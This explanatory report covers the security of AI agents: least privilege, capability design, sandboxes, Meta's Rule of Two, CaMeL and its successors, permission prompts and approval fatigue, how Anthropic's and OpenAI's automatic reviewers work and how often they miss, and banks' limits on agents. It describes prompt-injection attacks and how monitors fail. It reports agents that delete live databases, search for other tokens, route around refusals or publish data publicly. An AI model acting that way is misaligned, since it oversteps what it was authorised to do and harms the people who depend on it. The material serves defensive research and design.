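The idea of limiting what a program can reach is much older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for computers that several people share. One is *least privilege*, which means that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. Another is that access should be denied by default, so that the rules list what is allowed. A mistake in such a list usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets something through, perhaps without anyone noticing.

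Saltzer and Schroeder describe two ways to record permissions. With an *access control list*, each file has a list of the people who may use it. With a *capability*, a program holds a ticket that nobody can forge, and the system gives access to the file to whoever presents it.

*Object capabilities* apply the ticket idea inside a programming language. A program can use an object, such as a mailbox, only if it holds a reference to that object, and it can't invent a reference or look one up by name. The reference therefore serves as the permission. This was Hardy's remedy for the compiler that overwrote the billing file. The owner can also wrap a reference in a narrower one. For example, an agent might receive an object that sends email to only one address and that the owner can disable later. The agent then can't even express a request to email anyone else.

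Current permissions don't fully determine what a user could eventually access. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that to find out whether a user could ever read a file, one must also ask whether the user can change the file's permissions, then whether the user can change who may change them, and so on. Sharkey and colleagues' concept of reachable capability, introduced almost fifty years later, is much the same.

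### A permission set for paying invoices

Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its approved invoices. It could lend the agent its accountant's login, or it could write a permission set for the job. The figures here are invented:

| | Permission set | Accountant's login |
|---|---|---|
| Readable data | Approved invoices and the matching orders | Everything the accountant can open, including payroll |
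| Payees | 40 existing suppliers, at the bank details on file | Anyone |
| Amount | Up to $5,000 per payment | The accountant's own limit |
| Rate | Up to $30,000 a day in total | The bank's limit |
| Editable records | None | The supplier list, bank details and more |
| Expiry | Friday at 6 p.m. | When the session ends or the password changes |
| Who can revoke it | The finance manager or the security team, at any time | The same people, but they may lock out the accountant too |

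The row on editable records matters for the reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave. If the agent could edit the supplier list, it could add any payee, and the limit on payees would not restrict whom it could pay. The daily total guards against many small payments, such as the ten $45 refunds that each passed a $50 limit.

A hijacked agent with the permission set could pay out at most $30,000 a day until Friday, and only to existing suppliers, so an attacker who isn't one of them would get nothing directly. If the agent had the login instead, it could add the attacker's account as a payee and keep paying until it hit a limit or somebody noticed.

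The permission set still has a gap. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and renews it to keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount are both permitted, but the company now has a new contract that nobody authorised.

A stricter payment tool would close this gap. It would accept only an invoice number, and the company's server would look up the approved invoice, fill in the supplier and amount, and refuse to pay the same invoice twice. The renewal has no approved invoice, so the tool would not pay for it.

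This leaves the model almost nothing to decide about the payment, so an ordinary program could handle it just as well. The agent is more useful for reading messy invoices and matching them to orders. The company can therefore give it fairly free access to the documents and hardly any to the money.

### Where to enforce the limits

Permissions limit an agent only if some system enforces them. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so the payment service itself should enforce the payment limits.

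A sandbox limits which files and programs the agent can reach. The invoice agent's sandbox might contain one folder of documents and no tokens from other jobs. OpenAI warns that a harness doesn't provide this isolation by itself.

A *network allowlist* lets the agent's machine contact only listed addresses. The invoice agent might need only two, one for the accounting system and one for the payment service. Without an allowlist, an agent with a shell can bypass the restrictions on its other tools. But an allowlist usually checks only which site receives the data, not which account. If the list includes a file-sharing service, the agent could upload the company's documents to a stranger's folder there.

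Short-lived tokens limit how long access can be misused, whether through a mistake or theft. In the arrangement OpenAI describes, a person's request creates a token for that one task. A trusted service exchanges it for narrower credentials, each for a particular resource and action, and keeps these outside the model's context. A token that lasts ten minutes is useless to someone who finds it the next day. It offers less protection against the agent using it, since ten minutes is enough time to make a payment.

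Companies also need a way to cut an agent off early. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. An access token may keep working after the task ends, and revoking it doesn't stop work already under way.

Spending caps limit the loss if everything else fails, provided that one cap covers all the company's agents together.

Separating test and live systems confines an agent's mistakes to a copy only if the credentials are separate too. PocketOS's agent was working on the test copy when it deleted the live database. On Railway, according to Abdelwahab, administrators can restrict an environment so that other team members can still deploy code to it but can't see its settings, logs or variables. This helps keep keys away from agents, because developers often store keys in those variables.

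All these limits need maintenance. An update may add new actions to a read-only connector, so OpenAI advises blocking new actions until the connector's owner has reviewed them. The guide warns that controls that hinder legitimate work can push people toward less supervised tools, but it doesn't measure how much useful work such controls prevent.

### Making actions reversible

Permissions can also determine whether anyone can undo an agent's actions. Chen and colleagues observe that two interfaces may let an agent do the same number of things and still differ greatly in how much damage they allow and how easily someone can reverse it. Deletion, for example, consists of two actions, marking data for removal and erasing it. If an agent is only permitted to mark data, its owner can still correct a mistake.

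Railway's 48-hour delay works this way. Since the PocketOS incident, it has covered deletions through the API and, Abdelwahab adds, the backups too.

OpenAI's guide uses the term *maximum completed effect* for the most consequential thing an agent can bring about before somebody else has to make a decision. The delay reduced the maximum completed effect of a deletion request from the loss of a volume to a scheduled deletion that the customer can cancel.

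The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. If a company's agent deletes a volume on Friday evening, the company has until Sunday evening to find out. The agent must also not be allowed to skip the delay. Some customers may want the option to skip it for good reasons, such as erasing personal data on request.

The same method would suit the invoice agent. Its payments could wait until the next morning with little harm if the invoices aren't due that day. Disclosure is harder to deal with, because it can't be undone once an outsider has read the document. OpenAI therefore tells companies to treat reading sensitive data as potentially irreversible, even though it changes nothing in their systems.

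### Why permissions must follow data

Suppose the company also lets its invoice agent read payroll, to answer questions from staff, and email suppliers, to ask about their invoices. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but with both in place, a supplier could hide an instruction in an invoice that makes the agent email them everyone's salary figures. A rule that checks only the recipient would allow the message, because the agent may email that supplier. To block it, the rule would also have to check where the contents came from.

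Saltzer and Schroeder used the phrase "putting strings on information" for controlling what someone can do with information after receiving it. Their example is a tax adviser who needs a client's income figures but shouldn't pass them on to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They knew of few computer systems that could enforce such a restriction, and all of them were incomplete. One, called ADEPT, tracked the secrecy level of everything that went into a file and gave the output the highest of those levels.

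One simple approach is to look at an agent's abilities in combination. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally all at once. If an agent has all three, an attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that get the agent to send the private data out.

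It is easy to accidentally let an agent communicate with the outside world. A tool that loads images from the web can leak data, because the agent can write a secret into the image's address. GitHub's MCP server had all three properties. It could read comments that anyone could write, open private code and publish changes.

Willison doubts that filters can make the combination safe, and he considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure. If each attack had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. He also notes that users often create the combination themselves by connecting tools from different companies, which none of those companies can prevent.

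### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a design rule. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should have supervision, such as human approval. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers making changes as well as sending messages. An injected instruction to delete a mailbox does harm even if no data leaves it.

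Meta gives the example of an email assistant. It could read only messages from trusted senders, which removes the first property. It could work in a test mailbox with no private data, which removes the second. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the messages, which removes the third. Each version lacks something people might want from an email assistant.

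The invoice agent appears to need all three properties, since it reads documents from outside, has access to private accounts and makes payments. A fixed supplier list might count as removing the third property, like the email assistant's trusted recipients. The rule leaves the company to judge whether 40 suppliers are few enough, or trustworthy enough.

An agent's combination of permissions can also change partway through a session. In Meta's example, the agent first browses the web without access to private data, then loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch is one-way because text from the web may still be in the agent's context.

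Memory that lasts between sessions weakens this separation, because an injection saved in one session can return in a later one. Ash's link to an outsider's "constitution" could return this way. A company that uses the rule should therefore treat a memory file as untrusted unless it knows where everything in the file came from.

The rule also covers only prompt injection attacks. A coding agent that reads only its company's own files has two of the properties and satisfies the rule, but it could still delete a database by mistake. Meta acknowledges this limit and also recommends least privilege.

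### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is a way to let one agent have all three properties. It tracks each piece of data through the task. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

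1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the latest email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it with its source and with who may read it.
3. A *quarantined* model reads the email and returns an address. This model has no tools.
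4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending, the interpreter applies a policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user.

CaMeL's developers call the labels capabilities, but they describe data and are different from Hardy's references.

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's whole mailbox. The privileged model never receives the instruction, and the quarantined model can't forward anything. The program has no forwarding step, and nothing in the email can add one.

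An attacker could still make the quarantined model return a false address for Bob. Willison's earlier two-model design, from 2023, had the same weakness. CaMeL's labels and policies are meant to catch the false address in step 5.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

CaMeL's developers say it effectively solves AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents on everyday tasks with and without prompt injections. Other researchers later reran the tests and found which parts of the design provide the security and which have the largest drawbacks.

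In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with and without its policies. They compared it with Randori, their successor to CaMeL. The table shows the results for the two models they tested on both systems.

| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
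| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

The policies blocked every attack but lowered task completion by about 30 points, because many of the tasks involve acting on information from outside. With so few tasks, the margins of error are around 20 points or more, so the differences between Randori and CaMeL without policies could be due to chance.

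Most of the security came from fixing the program in advance. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attack needed a step that the task's program would never include. The policies mattered only in the other 47 and in one odd case, where the task told the agent to follow the instructions in a file exactly. The privileged model therefore wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file asked for, which gave the attacker back the control that the design was meant to remove.

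The policies may be more worthwhile than they appear from these figures. They prevented only a handful of attacks, but AgentDojo's attacks are fixed in advance. A real attacker who could guess the program would concentrate on the data that passes through it, which only the policies protect.

Another experiment, in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), ran groups of agents without any policies, so its results show the effect of the fixed program alone. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds a sensor missing can look for another, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already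 provides for that.

In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The rate without CaMeL varied widely by model, from 36.1% for GPT-4.1 to 1.5% for Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. CaMeL therefore had almost no successful attacks to prevent on the newest models in this test. The researchers caution against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, because attackers who adapted their methods found weaknesses in every frontier model tested in a large public competition.

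### How the successors change the bargain

Randori completes more tasks than CaMeL with policies partly because its planner can make exceptions. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the planner can *endorse* the file's contents, marking them as acceptable for a payment. It does this before the agent sees any outside data, so an injection can't trigger an endorsement. With endorsement disabled, MiMo-v2.5 completed 54.2% of the tasks instead of 64.6%.

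Endorsement also explains Randori's two failures. Both were on a task that told the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, so the agent made the wrong payment while following the user's instruction. Garby and colleagues consider this a limit of any defence that tracks where data comes from, since the real and false requests come from the same source.

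In the invoice example, the payment service could pay only suppliers on a list that the document can't change. A false invoice with an unknown account number would then go unpaid even if the agent treated it as genuine. This remedy doesn't depend on tracking data.

Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's labels can miss a leak, because its interpreter updates a variable's label only when the program changes that variable. If a program changes a variable only when a customer's balance is low, an unchanged variable reveals that the balance is high, but it has no label marking it as secret. Randori's interpreter has a computer-checked proof that rules out such leaks, except where the planner has deliberately endorsed something.

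Labels can also get lost when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a database agent, a messaging agent and a coordinating agent each ran CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague called Julie. The database contained an injected instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

The coordinator included the summary, which contained the injection, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's wishes and wrote a program that sent both messages. Each agent had followed its own rules, but the untrusted text had become a trusted instruction as it passed between them.

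The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter blocks tool data from entering an instruction. No attack in their tests succeeded against it. It lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

### What these limits can't do

All these designs require somebody to know in advance what the task will involve. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a review that describes several safer designs, which work by preventing the agent from solving arbitrary tasks. This restriction matters little for an agent that pays invoices. It matters much more for a research assistant, whose user may not know which sources it will need until it has read the first few.

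The planning is harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to these agents. The planner had to prepare for every window and notice that might appear, without seeing any of them. Its programs contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 in AgentDojo. On OSWorld, the system kept at most 57% of the performance that frontier models achieve without these restrictions. False information on the screen could still influence which of the prepared branches the agent took.

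Limiting access can't stop an agent from misusing the access it needs. An agent that is allowed to read invoices can summarise them misleadingly, and one that is allowed to pay 40 suppliers can pay a favoured one first every time, all within its permissions. A company could remove those permissions, but then the agent couldn't do its job.

A series of individually acceptable steps can also add up to harm. CaMeL checks each tool call against its policies as it happens, using the tool, its inputs and their labels. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) point out that such policies can't naturally express rules about a whole task, such as requiring the agent to close every security incident it opens. Their system maps the possible paths through the agent's program and checks these whole-task rules on every path before the program runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives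 that path as an example and tries again. The map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe programs.

Rules about combinations of actions stop only the combinations that somebody thought to forbid. A rule could require an agent that pays invoices to check each one against an order first. But the agent could still pay every supplier on Monday and leave the company unable to pay wages on Tuesday, unless someone had foreseen that problem and set a minimum balance.

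## Approving actions one at a time: people and classifiers

An employee who must approve each of the invoice agent's payments can judge each case individually. For example, they may notice that a payment on Monday would leave too little for Tuesday's wages, even if no rule covers this.

The scaffold pauses before each tool call and asks the user to approve it, for example by showing a shell command with a choice of yes or no. If the user says no, the scaffold tells the model, which can then try something else. No tool call runs without the user's consent, so the user seems to be in charge.

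A coding agent may ask for permission hundreds of times a day, and almost every request is harmless. Users stop reading closely and click yes out of habit, which researchers call *approval fatigue*. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that users have to supervise the agent while also trying to get their own work done.

### How users answer prompts, and how they avoid them

In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Yet users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

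A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97% of an agent's commands are fine, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. Comparing this rate with the approval rate for plans doesn't prove carelessness either, because a user may reject a safe plan for solving the wrong problem.

Users' settings are better evidence that many of them want to avoid the prompts. An *allow-rule* lets the scaffold run any matching command without asking. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts with the name of an interpreter, such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad as the first, because an agent can write any program and pass it to the interpreter. If these are shares of all active users, as they seem to be, almost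 everyone who wrote an allow-rule for shell commands wrote a very broad one. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

OpenAI's engineers saw the same habit among their colleagues. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of them allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed the command that starts another copy of OpenAI's coding agent with its safeguards off.

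Prompts can also be hard to judge, even for an attentive user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. The user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorises whatever the script contains.

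Many careful programmers also approve some actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61%. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general.

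### The study with planted commands

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to *auto mode*, a setting in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user.

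The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed. Both missed another 110.

The testers' detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers missed about five in six even early in a session.

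People would probably do better at work than they did in the study. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. They knew they were in a study, but not what it measured. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default.

Independent studies have found both lower and much higher detection rates. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave 303 people realistic jobs, such as choosing a candidate from résumés, to do with an agent that an attacker had compromised. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails and travel. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni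 and colleagues, 2026) had volunteers approve or deny office tasks.

| Study | Harmful actions | Share that people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | An attack hidden in an ordinary task | 8.6% of participants noticed |
| Anthropic | One planted command per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 requests | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 requests | 59.6% |

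People caught roughly half of the harmful requests when these made up about half of what they saw, and far fewer when a single harmful action appeared among routine ones. Real work is more like the second situation, so I expect real detection rates to be closer to Anthropic's figure than to Yan's. But the two figures also differ in other ways. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, which is easier to judge than a shell command. Yan also counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, including a phone call to the airport that 88% of participants approved and that many people would welcome.

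In one of two other arrangements Yan tested, a model reviewed every action first and passed the doubtful ones to a person. The model flagged all seven overreaching actions, but people then approved them 46% of the time.

In the other arrangement, participants wrote a rule for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting things, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them later. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them, compared with 40% among people who reviewed each action individually. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected, but Yan's study can't show why. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment ended, so the groups may have differed from the start.

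### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to share their data. It used a model to grade the harm in each session. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

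These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, but suppose the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Out of 10,000 sessions of each kind, about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would then contain serious harm, even though the published percentage is lower for auto mode. Users also chose their own mode, and people who approve manually may do so because their work is riskier.

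### How auto mode decides

Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* divides actions into three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run at once. So do commands that match a user's narrow allow-rules. Auto mode ignores the very broad rules, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.
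2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, since the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere.

The classifier is itself a language model, with written instructions about what to block. It first makes a quick choice to allow or block the action, blocking if in doubt. If it chooses to block, it looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before making a final decision.

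The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The scaffold removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, where an attacker's instructions are most likely to appear. But without this information, the classifier can't always trace where a detail came from. If an agent asks to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked that name up or made it up.

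The instructions treat anything the agent decided for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code) doesn't authorise deleting them in bulk from a shared server. An agent that hits a login error may not search the machine for other tokens. PocketOS lost its database after an agent did roughly that.

When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason and the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user. This limit is useful because agents tend to look for another route after a refusal, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out, and the other route may be no better. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead, but the classifier blocked the attempt.

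### False alarms and misses

A classifier can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* blocks a harmless action, and a *false negative* lets a dangerous one through. Making the classifier stricter usually produces more false positives and fewer false negatives.

In March 2026, Anthropic published these rates for each stage of its classifier:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
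|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 0.4% comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude tried to do more than the user authorised, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the full classifier missed 5.7%.

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. If Anthropic had kept the stricter version, which blocked one harmless action in twelve, users would soon have gone back to switching the checks off.

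In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, a user asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier takes this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review when the stakes are high, such as for important changes to live systems.

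*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, found far more misses. It used 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope wasn't. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. Part of the reason is that the classifier never reviews edits to project files, the second tier, which made up 37% of the 253 actions that changed something. When the usual command wasn't available for a clean-up task, agents often got the same effect by editing a file that records the system's state. But even among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

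Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous cases. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since their test in April. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked it with artificial examples, Anthropic gave it more information about the project it protects, and its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%. But ambiguous requests are common in ordinary work, and a classifier that mostly errs on questions of consent will do worst on them.

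Auto mode's record against prompt injection is weak evidence that its classifier stops these attacks, because the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection in this test. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded.

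OpenAI's equivalent, called Auto-review, has a separate agent review only the actions that would leave the sandbox. In Trębacz and colleagues' example of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The working agent found another way in four of those seven cases, so it stopped to ask a person three times instead of 720. The reviewer missed about 10% of artificial cases of overeager behaviour. It never sees what an agent does inside the sandbox, and OpenAI doesn't consider it a protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims.

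### Why a better check can come with more harm

Removing the prompts changes how much an agent does as well as which actions go through. With a classifier, an agent no longer has to wait for a person, so it can work all night, alongside ten others. The expected number of harmful actions that get through is

H = N × d × m

where N is the number of actions, d is the share that are dangerous and m is the share of dangerous actions that the check misses.

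Suppose a team's agents take 10,000 actions a month, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. That makes ten dangerous actions. If people miss 86.4% of them, like Anthropic's testers, 8.6 get through. A classifier that misses 11% lets through 1.1. The team is so pleased that it runs more agents for longer, and they now take 100,000 actions a month. Of the 100 dangerous ones, 11 get through. The check is almost eight times better, and the team suffers more harm than before. (The volumes and the share of dangerous actions are invented.)

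Total harm falls if the number of actions grows by a factor smaller than the ratio of the two miss rates, here 86.4 / 11, or about 7.9. Anthropic says that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more code changes, which suggests that actions increased far less than eightfold, although they may have grown faster than the number of finished changes.

The conclusion depends heavily on which miss rates apply. If people missed 40%, as in Yan's study, and the classifier missed 17%, 2.4 times as much activity would cancel the benefit. If the classifier missed 81%, as on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, Anthropic's inattentive testers would be almost as good as the classifier, and 7% more activity would cancel the benefit. For users who had already switched off all checks, the miss rate was 100%, so any classifier reduces the harm unless it leads them to do much more.

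More work also brings more benefit, so a team may reasonably accept 11 harmful actions in exchange for ten times the output. But a company that can survive only one deleted database should care about the total number of harmful actions, not the rate. The calculation also assumes that d stays the same, but d may rise if people give unsupervised agents harder jobs.

### Approving plans, irreversible actions or finished work

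A person can instead approve a whole plan. This takes one decision rather than hundreds, and the plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve, which a single command rarely does. However, approving a plan limits the agent only if the scaffold holds it to that plan. CaMeL does this by fixing the program in advance, but the agent then completes considerably fewer tasks. Without enforcement, the agent can depart from the plan as soon as something unexpected happens.

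One compromise is for the user to check the agent's work a few times during a task. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, modelled the time that users spend checking for errors, finding them, correcting them and repeating the work, and used the model to choose when the agent should pause. In a test with 48 people, these pauses reduced completion time by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The study measured time and preference, so it doesn't show whether such pauses catch dangerous actions.

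Another option is to ask only about actions that nobody can undo. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, gives a reason to expect fewer prompts to work better, using a simulated reviewer who tires. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action after ℓ earlier reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Suppose a reviewer can do 25 reviews before tiring. They catch every dangerous action up to that point, half after 50 reviews, and a fifth from 65 onwards. In a simulation with 125 actions, sending all of them to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64 let 42% through.

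Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. Anthropic's testers did get worse with repetition, but they started at 17% rather than 100%, so fewer prompts alone may not help much. The same model shows how an attacker could hide one malicious action behind many harmless requests.

The prompts that remain also need to contain the right information. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains. People approved 55% of harmful requests with an ordinary prompt, 32.5% when they also saw the original instruction and a full log, and 24.2% when the prompt stated the combined effect of the steps. Most of the improvement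 came from the extra information, and the difference between the last two rates could be due to chance. The better prompts also took longer to read, and the median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33. Reviewers could easily spend that long on each of three prompts a day, but would find it hard to keep up for hundreds.

This arrangement depends on knowing which actions are irreversible. Users could make the same deletion through Railway's dashboard or its API, but only one of them allowed time to cancel it. *Let the Agent Do It?* therefore recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major platforms are adding similar features, including warnings about irreversible actions and ways to redirect an agent mid-task.

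When an action can be undone, people can review it after the work is finished. Auto mode relies on this for edits to project files. But people notice visible failures much more readily than hidden faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They readily found the fault when a test visibly failed, but when the faulty code passed the available checks, they often missed it and remained confident in their work.

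Reviewing finished code also can't reveal actions that left no trace in it, such as opening a file of passwords. To catch those, someone has to log the agent's actions and read the log, but only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited what their agents did.

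## Limits set by banks, platforms and regulators

An agent's real-world power depends partly on whether other organisations will deal with it. Even if a user switches off every permission check, a bank still has to accept the agent's payments. In the refund example, the money moved only when the payment company changed its own records. Flights, share sales and deliveries also require an airline, a broker or a shop to act on the agent's request. In October 2026, several large US banks decided that they mostly wouldn't deal with agents.

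### The banks' response

The immediate cause seems to have been Muse, Meta's personal assistant, which launched in September and can make bookings and purchases. The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?* puts its downloads at more than 10 million. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026), citing the news site Axios, reports that many bank customers had given an agent their username and password.

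National Law Review (2026) describes most of the measures that followed:

| Company | Agent logs in as the customer | Agent reads data | Agent moves money |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocked | Through services such as Plaid | Blocked |
| Charles Schwab | Blocked | Connection in development | Blocked |
| Citigroup | Blocked | Through approved services | Blocked |
| Bank of America | Restricted | Through approved services | Blocked for now |
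| Wells Fargo | At the customer's risk | At the customer's risk | At the customer's risk |

Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Bank of America will keep its limits on AI agents until it has worked out who is liable for payments that an agent authorises. Under Wells Fargo's terms, which took effect on 24 November, the bank may treat an agent's requests as the customer's own and may still block particular agents (Wells Fargo, 2026, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*).

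JPMorgan blocks AI agents and can rely on a liability clause if one gets through. From 1 January 2027, the clause treats a customer who gives an agent access as having authorised everything it does. Citi added similar terms in November, and TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that PNC and Citizens did the same.

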